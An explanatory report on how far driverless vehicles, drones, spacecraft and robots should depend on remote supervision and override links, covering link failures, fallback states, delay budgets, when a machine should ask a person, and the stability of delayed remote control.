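# How far autonomous machines should depend on remote supervision and override links

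## What a supervision link does and how it can fail

Driverless cars, drones, ships, rockets, spacecraft, some weapons and a growing number of software agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) operate for long stretches with nobody at the controls. Most are still connected to a person or another computer elsewhere that receives data from the machine, sends it advice or instructions, and may be able to order it to stop. A supervision link is any communication channel that carries this traffic, whether over a mobile network, a satellite, a dedicated radio or the internet. Aviation has a narrower term, the command and control (C2) link. *Frequently Used Terms*, a glossary from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), defines it as the data link between a remotely piloted aircraft and its pilot station for managing the flight.

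If a machine cannot work without its supervision link, a break in the link leaves it stranded or, worse, moving with nobody in charge. Removing this dependence lets the machine keep working through a break, but it may also persist in a mistake that people elsewhere can see but cannot correct. Better onboard software helps a machine cope with a broken link and makes mistakes rarer, but it doesn't give people outside a way to stop the mistakes that remain.

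The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005), written for the US Navy, explains that a more autonomous vehicle needs more capable sensors and processors but can rely less on communications. Undersea vehicles needed more onboard autonomy than aircraft because they had to work without contact with an operator. The committee also objected to scales that assign a whole vehicle one "level of autonomy", because a mission consists of many activities and designers can choose a different degree of independence for each.

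### Command, supervision and override

A link can be used for command, supervision or override. In command, the machine does not act without instructions sent over the link. In supervision, people use the link to watch the machine and answer its requests for advice. An override is an instruction, such as an order to stop, that takes precedence over what the machine would do by itself. A machine can depend on its link for one of these uses and not for the others.

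Letters to Senator Edward Markey from Aurora (2026), a developer of driverless trucks, and six other American companies give some of the most detailed public descriptions of their remote staff. Tesla's robotaxis drive themselves, and employees connect to a car only when internal software assigns them a request for help. As a last resort, an employee may take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). The car depends on the link for command during that manoeuvre but does not need anyone to watch it for the rest of the trip.

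Remote staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate Motional's cars. In its letter, Motional describes the cars as able to operate safely when communications degrade. The company still has them stop when they lose the connection, partly out of caution and partly so that staff can keep track of the fleet.

Dependence on override is harder to notice. The National Research Council reproduced a scale from an American programme for uncrewed combat aircraft that included a level called "management by exception". At that level, the aircraft carries out certain functions automatically, and the operator can cancel or redirect them within a set time. If the link fails, the aircraft can carry on as before, so its behaviour may not reveal that the operator has lost the power to cancel until someone tries to use it. One remedy is an expiring permission, which is authority to operate that ends after a set time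 unless someone outside renews it. However, the machine then needs the link to continue operating.

A supervision link can also lack an override. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, lets its staff suggest or approve driving choices, but the onboard software may reject, adjust or delay them. The company's letter calls the staff "incapable of overriding the vehicle". This restriction limits the harm a careless or hostile instruction can do. Taken literally, it also means that an employee who sees a shuttle making a mistake cannot force it to stop.

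### Remote driving and remote assistance

For road vehicles, the most important distinction is between remote driving and remote assistance. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time, while a remote assistant gives information or advice and the vehicle keeps control of its own movement. The AVSC, an industry consortium whose best practice several of the companies follow, describes remote assistance as guidance without direct control (AVSC, 2023).

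*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for whether a remote operator is assisting a vehicle or driving it. It divides the vehicle's software into three stages: sensing the surroundings, planning a path, and acting on the plan through the steering, throttle and brakes. The operator is assisting if their input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and driving if it goes to the controllers or actuators. The equipment in the control room does not determine which it is. Suppose a car has stopped for a dark patch on the road that may be only a shadow. An operator uses a steering wheel and pedals to show that they would drive straight over it, and the car's software takes this as information about the patch, then plans its own path. By this test, the operator has assisted the car.

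The test helps in judging a design because it shows what the vehicle loses when the link fails. A vehicle that loses its remote assistant is still driven by its own software, but one that loses its remote driver has no driver unless something on board takes over. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator among the seven companies, reports that it has no remote drivers. In its letter, Waymo also describes a tool with which a specialist could move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour and at fixed steering angles; staff have used it only in training. Under the test, using this tool is remote assistance if the angles go to the car's planning software as a proposal, and remote driving if they go to its steering as an order.

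The law in some places already treats remote assistance and remote driving differently. Under Germany's rules for driverless vehicles, as Shi and colleagues read them, the remote "technical supervisor" is an assistant, because the vehicle must check every proposed manoeuvre and may refuse it. Remote driving has been legal on German public roads only since December 2025, under an ordinance that runs for five years. In Britain, the national standards body, BSI (2023), counts a person as driving remotely even if they only monitor the road, ready to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention. Its definition of remote assistance excludes such interventions. The British definition seems the better guide for deciding how good a link must be, since a person whose job is to brake in time needs a fast link whether or not they also steer.

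Experts disagree about whether losing remote assistance is as harmless as its definition suggests. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, quoted in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, accepted that under the industry definition the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safety, so frequent calls for help add cost but not danger. He was concerned about a confused vehicle that does not call. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) went further and argued that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers, and that the safety of the car and assistant should be judged together. Shi and colleagues' analysis lends him some support. If an assistant tells a car that a space is clear and the car enters an area its software would have avoided, the software may ignore an object it had detected and can no longer be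 relied on to prevent a collision. They hold that the assistant must then watch continuously. During those few seconds, both the advice and the link that carries the pictures are safety-critical.

### The terms for losing contact

A hypothetical driverless delivery van illustrates the remaining terms. It travels through a town at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with support from staff at a remote centre. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions (place, speed, weather, traffic) for which its makers designed the driving system. For this van, that might be mapped town streets at up to 50 km/h, in rain but not snow.

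A heartbeat is a short message that one side sends at fixed intervals to show that the link and the sender still work. If the centre sends the van one every second, an illustrative figure, the van covers 13.9 metres between heartbeats. A single missing heartbeat may mean very little, so designers set a time limit. Lost link means that the link has been unusable for longer than that limit.

The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024), in force since 26 November 2026, carries ICAO's standards into national law and sets out what happens when a link is interrupted. The aircraft system first enters a "decision state". If the link does not recover within the permitted time, the system enters the lost-link state. Normal operation can then resume only after the remote pilot takes some action, even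 if the signal has returned. The rules also count a link as interrupted when it is too slow, breaks up or delivers unreliable data, so an interruption can occur while the pilot still has a signal.

Fallback is what the machine does on its own once the link is judged lost or no answer comes. For a road vehicle, the usual aim is a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for when the vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. The van might pull into a loading bay and switch on its hazard lights.

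Engineers call a system fail-safe if it responds to a fault by stopping its function and moving to a defined safe condition. Some machines cannot stop their function. An aircraft that has lost its link must keep flying among other traffic until it can land. *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, a NASA paper on uncrewed cargo flights, therefore identifies lost-link handling as a key barrier to bringing these flights into ordinary airspace. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses the term fail-degraded for a system that keeps functioning safely after a fault, but below its normal performance.

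Road vehicles can stop when the link fails, but they may not be able to do so safely. Brettin and colleagues describe how such vehicles may be neither kind of system. In their example, an automated car reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain, and a remote operator guides it through. Halfway along, the connection degrades. The operator can no longer control the car properly, and the onboard software is in conditions it was not designed for, so neither can be relied on to bring the car to a suitable stop. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated straight-line braking on an urban road and judged it unsafe under their assumptions about following traffic. A minimal risk condition can therefore still carry unacceptable risk.

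### How links fail

A link can go silent, deliver late, damaged or false messages, connect the machine to a centre where nobody is free, or be switched off by the company that provides it. A heartbeat signal detects only some of these failures.

The simplest failure is silence. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, attributes it in aircraft links to interference and to changes in how radio waves travel. Deliberate interference is called jamming. The link can also fail in only one direction. PilotsCafe's *Lost Link (LL)*, which reproduces a definition from the US Federal Aviation Administration, distinguishes the uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, from the downlink, which reports its status to the pilot. If only the van's downlink fails, the van still receives heartbeats from the centre and registers a healthy link, but the staff no longer receive its status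 reports.

Latency is the time a message takes to cross the link, either one way or round trip. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives companies' average one-way latencies as 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 at May Mobility. Motional's link takes 300 milliseconds from car to staff and 80 on the way back. With those delays, the van would travel 4.2 metres before a picture of the street reached the centre and another 1.1 metres before an instruction arrived. These distances leave out the time a person needs to think, which is usually the larger part of the delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the company's median one-way latency at 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. But Waymo's letter to the senator gives the average wait for a complete answer as "a matter of seconds", and the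 van would travel 42 metres in three seconds.

Messages can also arrive on time but be wrong. Noise or a software fault may corrupt them, or an attacker may send false signals that the receiver takes for genuine ones, which is called spoofing. An authorised person may also make a mistake, which encryption cannot prevent. All seven companies assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office's report cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus whose stop sign was out. One incident does not show how often such checks fail, but it points to a limit on them. Onboard software can reject a path with a cyclist in it because it detects the cyclist, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer when it requested help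 because it could not resolve the situation itself.

Supervision can also fail because nobody answers a vehicle's request. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 or so. The ratio is workable because most exchanges last seconds and the car resolves most of its requests before a person replies. But it depends on vehicles needing help at different times, and in San Francisco and Wuhan many robotaxis stopped at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables many machines, or a machine and its backup, together. Heartbeats can't detect an unanswered request, because the link is still working, so the vehicle needs a separate time limit on the answer. Under Aurora's safety requirements, a truck should stay safe if no specialist responds for any reason, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

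A link can also fail because its provider decides to cut or restrict it. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) relays a Reuters report that Elon Musk ordered staff to cut the Starlink satellite service over parts of Ukraine in September 2022, and that Ukrainian surveillance drones suddenly went dark. SpaceX, Starlink's operator, called the report inaccurate. The company's action against Russian users is better documented. Russian forces had obtained terminals through third countries and were mounting them on strike drones by the end of 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Ukraine's defence minister then announced a "whitelist" of approved terminals. Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026) describes another measure, a 90 km/h speed limit on terminals in Ukraine.

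When a provider cuts off a link, the machine cannot distinguish this from any other loss of connection, but waiting for better reception will not restore the link. The cut-off can also affect every machine on the same service at once. Sierra Leone's rules forbid the provider of an aircraft's link to end it intentionally without the remote pilot's explicit consent. The operator of a delivery van on an ordinary mobile network would have to look for similar protection in its contract.

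## Deciding which functions may depend on the link

A driverless van brakes for pedestrians, reads road signs, plans routes and sometimes has to decide whether to enter a closed street. Its makers can treat these functions differently, keeping braking entirely on board, for example, while having the van wait for a person at the remote centre to decide about the closed street. For each function, a designer can ask whether there is time to consult the remote centre, whether the centre has anything to add, and whether consulting it is likely to do less harm than letting the machine decide alone.

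Makers of cargo drones already divide functions in this way. In *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management*, Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel (2026) describe aircraft that carry out a mission plan uploaded by the operator. If an engine or the link fails, a separate onboard function switches to a prepared alternative, such as an emergency landing at another airport. In one existing design, only the pilot may change the flight plan or the mission's goals. Nagarajan and colleagues want to move some of this replanning on board, because an operator with a poor link or outdated information may not be able to send a good new plan in time.

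### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced the best-known description of how people and machines divide work, a ten-level scale for remotely operated underwater vehicles. In its usual form, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3, and a single recommendation at level 4. It carries out its recommendation at level 5 if the person approves, and at level 6 unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At levels 7 to 9, the computer acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, but does so only if asked at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10, it acts alone and ignores the person.

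When the person is at the far end of a link, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because it changes what the machine does if it receives no answer. A level 5 machine does nothing, while a level 6 machine goes ahead, as under management by exception.

The main objection to the scale, raised by the National Research Council, is that a whole machine has no single level. The van might be at level 10 for emergency braking and level 5 for entering a closed street. Calling it a "level 7" vehicle would not show what happens to either function when the link fails. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) deals with part of this problem by giving separate levels to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

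The National Research Council also found signs that thinking in single levels had influenced designs. When its committee plotted several military vehicles by independence and mission complexity, most fell close to a single line. The committee inferred that designers were not choosing the degree of independence separately from mission complexity. Its counterexample was a thermostat, which is completely autonomous but does a very simple job.

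Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to David Kaber, agreed with him that such scales may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The levels are still convenient for describing a single function, but they provide no rule for choosing which level to use.

### Is there time to ask?

A function can depend on a remote answer only if

time allowed ≥ delay to the centre + time for a person to respond + delay back.

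The time allowed runs from when the machine can first detect the problem to the last moment when acting on it still helps. The person's response time includes any wait for someone to become free. If the right-hand side is larger than the time allowed, the function must be on board, however skilled the remote operators are.

Landing on Mars is the clearest case of a function that cannot depend on the link. According to NASA JPL's *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile*, the Perseverance rover took about seven minutes in February 2021 to slow from nearly 20,000 km/h at the top of the atmosphere to a stop on the surface. A radio signal took more than 11 minutes to reach Earth. By the time the team heard that the descent had begun, the rover was already on the ground, and any reply would have taken another 11 minutes or more to arrive. The rover therefore handled the whole landing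 by itself.

The delay depends on the distance between Earth and Mars, which the Canadian Space Agency's *Planet Mars in numbers* gives as 55.7 to 401 million km. Light covers that distance in 3.1 to 22.3 minutes, so a round trip takes 6.2 to 44.6 minutes. Even at the closest approach, a seven-minute descent outlasts the round trip by only about 48 seconds. Controllers who replied instantly could therefore help only with problems reported in about the first 48 seconds of the descent.

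Other functions of the same rover can depend on Earth, because it can stand still for days while scientists choose the next rock to examine. About every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio signals. *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* (McBrayer, Chai and Judd) gives an average disruption of 11.8 days, assuming that signals become unreliable when Mars appears within 2 degrees of the Sun. Robotic missions prepare by suspending activities. Choosing a rock can wait until the link returns, but a failing battery might need a response sooner.

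On Earth, a deadline can be too short even for a fast link. For example, a pedestrian might step out 25 metres ahead of the van while it is travelling at 50 km/h. If the van brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 13.8 metres to stop, which leaves 11.2 metres, or 0.8 seconds, before it must start braking. Link delays like Motional's, 300 milliseconds one way and 80 the other, would leave a remote person 0.42 seconds to see the pedestrian, understand the danger and react. Someone who needs 1.5 seconds would be more than a second late, and would still be too late with no link delay at all. Some rockets carry an onboard self-destruct system for similar reasons.

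The result changes if the van has stopped behind a broken-down lorry. If the van can wait 60 seconds before it seriously obstructs traffic, a person who answers in 10 seconds can help.

### What the remote side adds

Unless remote supervisors can contribute something a machine lacks, consulting them only adds another way to fail, even when there is time to do so. They may have additional knowledge, better judgement about what the machine has detected, legal authority to approve an action, or independence from a fault that has misled the machine.

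A robot may already have the information it would ask a remote person for. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot arm that failed to pick up or place objects, with the cause of each failure set in advance. When an object slipped from the gripper, a simple classifier using force measurements from the robot's wrist sensor identified the cause 98.6 per cent of the time, while the best classifier using camera images did so 54.5 per cent of the time. When the robot could not find an object, images were enough for 91 per cent accuracy. The experiment did not test human observers, but it suggests that a person watching a video feed might be worse at diagnosing a slipping grip than a classifier using the wrist sensor. Designers should check whether the robot's other sensors can identify the cause of a failure before having it ask a person.

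Autonomous vehicles on roads usually use remote assistance when they need human judgement. Shi and colleagues describe how a person may classify an unidentified object or interpret someone's hand gesture. People's advantage in these judgements shrinks as onboard software improves, so a function that needed the link at launch may not need it two years later.

Better software does not, however, give a machine legal authority. Nagarajan and colleagues discuss a plan for drone deliveries to an offshore wind farm in which the drone must get the wind farm operator's permission before it enters. If the turbine is not ready to receive it, the drone flies laps while it waits. An operator can sometimes grant permission before departure, so the drone does not need a link when it enters.

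Independence is the easiest of the four to overlook. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes a spacecraft whose designers left it out. DART, launched in April 2005, was supposed to approach the MUBLCOM satellite and manoeuvre around it without help. It could not receive commands from the ground, which its designers considered appropriate for a demonstration of autonomy.

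DART's main satellite navigation receiver gave velocities that were wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. The software's position estimate drifted from the measurements until the software reset itself, which happened about every three minutes. Staff on the ground noticed an irregularity while DART was some 40 km behind its target, MUBLCOM, and later saw that it was using far too much fuel, but they had no way to intervene. Less than 11 hours into the mission, DART flew into MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second while its navigation system calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating.

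DART's automatic collision-avoidance function activated 83 seconds before the impact, but it failed because it relied on the same navigation data as the guidance system. The spacecraft also carried a sensor that could measure the distance to the satellite directly, but the software never switched on that capability because DART had missed a waypoint by less than 2 metres.

A command link might have prevented DART's collision. The staff did not know a collision was coming, but the fuel use alone showed that something was wrong, which would have been reason enough to tell DART to back away. A separate onboard distance check could also have provided an independent safeguard, but people outside the machine can react to a symptom that no designer thought to check for. They lose much of that advantage if their screens show only the machine's interpretation of events.

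### Comparing the harms

If there is time to ask and the remote side has something to add, the remaining question is whether the machine can afford to get no answer. Let R be the expected harm if the remote side answers in time, A the harm if the machine decides alone, and D the harm if it asks and gets no answer. Usually D is greater than A, and A is greater than R. If p is the chance of a timely answer, the expected harm of asking is pR + (1 − p)D. Asking is better when this is less than A, which gives

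p > (D − A) / (D − R).

A better fallback makes dependence on the link more acceptable. With illustrative harms of R = 1, A = 4 and D = 10, the threshold is 6/9, so asking is better only if p exceeds about 0.67. At p = 0.5, asking has an expected harm of 5.5, against 4 for deciding alone. If a better fallback reduces D to 5, perhaps because the van can pull into a loading bay instead of stopping in a traffic lane, the threshold falls to 1/4. At p = 0.5, asking then has an expected harm of 3, so the van should ask.

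The threshold depends only on the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain, so the units do not matter. In the first case, an unanswered request makes things worse by 6 and a timely answer makes them better by 3, so the odds of a timely answer must be better than two to one. Designers who cannot put a figure on each harm may still be able to estimate the ratio.

The same request can have a very different D from one mission to another. As a last resort, the wind-farm drone may deliberately crash into the sea. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that a drone delivering humanitarian aid cannot do this, because there may be no known safe place for it to come down and later deliveries may depend on it. Under the formula, the aid drone therefore needs a more reliable answer, even though communications are likely to be poor in a disaster area.

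#### Asking, then taking the decision back

A machine can also ask, wait and then decide for itself. D is then roughly A plus the loss from the delay. If A is 4 and the delay adds a loss of 1, D is 5 and the threshold is again 0.25. This works only if the machine can still make its own decision after the wait, and make it no worse than before.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) develop a fuller version of this calculation in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. They replace the single p with the probability of a reply at each moment, and subtract a penalty for waiting that rises until a deadline. In their model, the machine can also gain time by accepting a further penalty, as the van might by slowing down.

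Simple rules for when to wait for a person failed at the University of Southern California, where software assistants managed meetings for a research group. An early version waited indefinitely for its user to answer while colleagues waited too. The developers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided alone. One assistant then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another, following a rule it had learned, postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. The limit had ended the indefinite waiting but had not improved the assistants' decisions. The replacement planned sequences of requests, delays and decisions in advance, and the group used it for more than six months.

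#### The chance of an answer when it matters

The p in the formula is the chance of an answer at the moment of need, which can be far below the average. Suppose the van's link works 98 per cent of the time and staff answer 95 per cent of requests before the deadline. Multiplying the two gives a p of 0.93. During a city-wide power cut, the link might work 60 per cent of the time and overloaded staff might answer 30 per cent of requests in time, which gives a p of 0.18, below both thresholds.

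If half of all requests of a certain kind come during power cuts, their average p is about 0.56. A designer who uses 0.93 would wrongly let the van ask even when D is 10. An even better policy would change with conditions, so that the van asks on an ordinary day but not during a power cut. For a Mars rover, p is close to zero during a period that its controllers can predict years ahead.

A machine can also update its estimate as it works. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a household-style robot that estimates how likely its human partner is to help. The estimate fell to 0.05 after two refusals in a row. It rose to 0.8 after the robot explained that it could not use scissors and the person agreed twice. This approach suits a robot that can tolerate a few refusals, but a van that detects a power cut through its own unanswered requests has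 already incurred D several times.

#### Wrong answers and the cost of asking

R should include the harm from wrong answers and the burden of interrupting someone. If these raise R from 1 to 3, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.86 when D is 10, and from 0.25 to 0.5 when D is 5.

Pathak and Krishna do a related calculation, which they trace to the classical theory of the value of information. They assume that a person always replies, and solve for how accurate the robot's diagnosis must be before it should act alone. They assign a penalty of 1 to a correct repair, 11 to a wrong one and 3 to a question. The person's answer is right 80 per cent of the time, useless 15 per cent and wrong 5 per cent. Under these assumptions, the robot should ask if its diagnosis has less than about a 59 per cent chance of being right. The expected penalty at 40 per cent is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, compared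 with 3.0 and 4.8 at 80 per cent. If the penalty for a question is 10, the robot should never ask.

All these formulas compare averages, and an average can hide a small chance of a catastrophe. Where D includes deaths, a designer may also need to set a limit on how often requests can go unanswered. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that such rules for software agents must account for whether an action is reversible. The off-switch game, a model from AI research, uses a similar comparison to determine whether a machine benefits from letting a person stop it.

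Applied to four of the van's functions, the procedure might give the results below. All the figures are illustrative.

| Function | Time allowed | Time for an answer | What the centre adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian | 0.8 seconds | 1.9 seconds | Nothing in time | On board |
| Passing a broken-down lorry | 60 seconds | 10 seconds | Judgement | Ask: p is 0.9 and the threshold 0.25 |
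| Restarting after a collision | Hours | Minutes | Legal authority | Wait for the centre |
| Noticing a wrong position estimate | 30 seconds | 15 seconds | Independence | Onboard check, plus a remote order to stop |

### Requests that nobody needed

If the machine decides as well as a remote person would, A equals R and the threshold is 1, so even a guaranteed answer brings no benefit. A needless request also occupies someone another machine may need, which lowers p for the whole fleet. This happened during a power cut in San Francisco, when Waymo's cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights.

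Simple triggers tend to produce such requests. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) worked with robots that explore tunnel-like spaces and sometimes get stuck. A typical fixed rule calls the operator when the robot has moved less than 4 centimetres in over 12 seconds, whether or not the operator could help. The researchers trained an alternative on records of 134 simulated missions to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much an intervention would help. In simulation and in a trial with a physical robot, it reduced unnecessary alerts and improved exploration, and it helped novices without making experts less effective.

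The training scheme rewards the software when the robot calls for help, nobody answers and it stays stuck, because the call was justified. That would be dangerous on a road, since the robot learns when help would be useful but not when it is unsafe to rely on getting it. The omission may be harmless for an exploration robot, which loses time when it is stuck. For a van in a traffic lane, the calculation would need to include D.

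Designers also cannot assume that a general-purpose AI model will judge well when to ask. Pathak and Krishna let six fairly small open models choose between acting and asking, and found that how often the models asked did not track a fourfold change in the cost of a question. In a separate test, moving the "cannot be determined" option from the bottom of a list to the top cut refusals to diagnose a failure from 78–100 per cent to 0–6 per cent in three of the six combinations of model and failure type. The models' stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend basing the decision to ask on measured accuracy and explicit costs.

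## Setting a delay budget and matching the kind of control to it

A delay budget lists each step in getting a response from a remote operator and how long it takes. Network transmission is only one of these steps. The camera also has to capture a picture, software has to compress it, a person has to notice something and respond, and the machine has to move its wheels or apply its brakes. The total delay largely determines whether a remote person can steer the machine or should only tell it where to go.

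### Where the time goes

Provost, Hawlader and colleagues measured the delay in remotely driving a prototype car at the University of Luxembourg in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026). They put motion sensors on the operator's steering wheel and on the car's. When the car's wheel moved, a light came on in front of the car's camera, and a sensor on the operator's screen registered the flash. The full loop over a commercial 5G network took 499 milliseconds on average, with 306 for the command to turn the car's wheel and 193 for the picture to come back.

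The table applies their figures to the delivery van at 50 km/h and adds an illustrative 1.5 seconds for a person to notice a hazard and respond.

| Part of the loop | Time (milliseconds) | Distance travelled (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 120 | 1.7 |
| Preparing the picture for sending | 39 | 0.5 |
| Network, van to centre | 15 | 0.2 |
| Preparing the picture for display | 11 | 0.1 |
| Screen | 8 | 0.1 |
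| Human reaction (illustrative) | 1,500 | 20.8 |
| Operator's wheel or pedals | 5 | 0.1 |
| Processing the command at both ends | 20 | 0.3 |
| Network, centre to van | 10 | 0.1 |
| Actuation | 270 | 3.8 |
| Total | about 2,000 | 27.8 |

The van then needs 13.8 metres to brake, so it stops about 41.5 metres from where it was when the hazard appeared. With a round-trip delay of 300 milliseconds, the van would still travel 4.2 metres before responding even if the operator reacted instantly.

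In the Luxembourg car, the network contributed only about 25 of the 499 milliseconds of delay, while the camera and the steering mechanism contributed nearly 400. Provost and colleagues estimated the camera and steering figures by subtracting everything else from the total, so they are less certain than the others. Still, replacing 4G with 5G shortened the median loop by only 18 milliseconds, and a better camera or steering actuator could shorten it far more. Faster encoding (video compression) can also reduce the delay. In *TeleMultiStream* (2026), a robot's mean encoding time fell from 19.9 to 4.0 milliseconds when it used its hardware more efficiently, and an 8.4-millisecond queue of waiting pictures almost disappeared.

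The Luxembourg car was parked with a clear view of the sky. When a vehicle is moving, the network can account for much more of the delay. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) cites American tests in city traffic in which 4G delays averaged 82 milliseconds, and an OECD report of delays in the United States of up to 358 milliseconds. A designer should therefore base the budget on delays measured on the roads the van will use.

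### Why variation can be worse than delay

People can adapt to a steady delay. A remote driver who knows that the van always turns half a second late can start each turn half a second early. If the delay is sometimes 0.2 seconds and sometimes 0.8, the same habit makes the van turn too early on one bend and too late on the next. The picture may also freeze and then jump, and during a half-second freeze at 50 km/h, the van travels 6.9 metres that the driver does not see.

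Software can make the delay steady by holding every picture until it reaches a fixed age. If pictures usually take 150 milliseconds but sometimes take 400, holding them all to 400 makes the video smooth but usually adds a quarter of a second of delay. With a shorter hold, some pictures arrive too late to show. The budget should therefore use a delay that the link rarely exceeds, such as the 99th percentile, instead of the average.

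The evidence is mixed on whether variable delay is harder for drivers than constant delay. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which people coped better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones. Neumeier (2023), in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios*, could not confirm this in a driving simulator, but the delay in that experiment changed between sections of road, not from one video frame to the next, and the track with varying delay was different from the tracks with constant delay. Neumeier's team also measured mobile networks while driving in Germany and found that they could support remote driving in principle, but their performance varied too much for it to work at all times.

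### When corrections make an error worse

Delay can turn a sensible correction into a growing swing. Suppose the van is slightly to one side of its lane, and the operator moves it back at a speed proportional to the error they see. If x is the sideways error, T the total delay and k the gain (how strongly the operator corrects), then

rate of change of x at time t = −k × x at time (t − T).

With a gain of 1 per second, the operator moves the van sideways at 1 metre per second for each metre of error. Without a correction, the error in this simple model stays as it is. The van settles back into its lane only if

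kT < π/2, or about 1.57.

At the limit, each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. The operator is still responding to the largest error when the van crosses the centre of the lane, so the correction is strongest when it should be zero. The van then goes equally far to the other side, and the cycle repeats every 4T.

People react faster when they are steering continuously than when a hazard surprises them. If, for illustration, the operator takes 0.3 seconds to react and the equipment adds 0.5, T is 0.8 seconds and the gain must stay below 1.96 per second. A gain of 1 brings the van back after some overshoot, while a gain of 2.5 makes each swing larger than the last. To avoid overshoot, kT must be no more than about 0.37, so the gain can be at most 0.46. A delayed operator therefore has to correct gently, which is a problem if the lane is narrow or the van is moving fast.

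Some machines do not stay put when left alone. A drone without onboard stabilisation may start to tilt and then tilt faster and faster. If its error grows at a rate a, the operator's gain must be larger than a to reverse the growth, but small enough to avoid the swings. A suitable gain exists only if

aT < 1.

If the tilt doubles every half-second, a is 1.39 per second (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.5), so T must be below 0.72 seconds. At a delay of 0.3 seconds, any gain (the strength of the correction) between 1.39 and about 4.4 works. At 0.6 seconds, the gain must be between 1.39 and about 1.8, and beyond 0.72 seconds no gain works. If a computer on board keeps the drone level, the remote pilot has to correct only its position, which changes much more slowly.

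These limits apply to corrections made in proportion to an old measurement. A human operator may instead anticipate the machine's movement, or stop correcting and wait. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) uses a simple automatic controller in place of the operator in simulations, but acknowledges that this leaves out human prediction, adaptation and reaction time. The researchers therefore also had people drive a one-tenth-scale car over a real wireless network. The formulas can identify designs that are likely to fail, but human operators have to test the rest.

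### What operators do with a late picture

In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963), people used a remote manipulator to pick up a small block at delays of up to 3.2 seconds. *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) reports that most operators adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy without being told to. They made a short movement, waited for the picture to catch up, then moved again. Waiting prevents growing swings from overcorrection, because the operator never corrects an error that an earlier movement may already have removed.

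Each wait adds roughly one delay and one reaction time to a task. If a task takes 10 seconds without delay and needs four waits, a 3-second delay and a 0.2-second reaction time raise it to 22.8 seconds. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested this estimate with a more capable arm that could move and turn in every direction. With the video delayed by 3.5 seconds, three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg. Completion time rose in proportion to the number of waits, and the delay hampered the final, precise positioning most.

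Move-and-wait suits a machine that can stop safely between movements. A van can use it to creep around a broken-down lorry, but not to drive along a road, where the van keeps moving while the operator waits. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* imposed a pace and a time limit on people guiding a robot arm along a path, because participants in early trials had started to move and wait.

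### How much delay a remote driver can handle

Provost and colleagues still cite older delay limits for continuous control. They cite a 2002 study of multiplayer computer games for the claim that performance worsens from 100 milliseconds and becomes unacceptable after 500, and a 2007 paper on remotely operated robots for a recommended maximum of 170 milliseconds. Neither source establishes how much delay is acceptable in a modern road vehicle.

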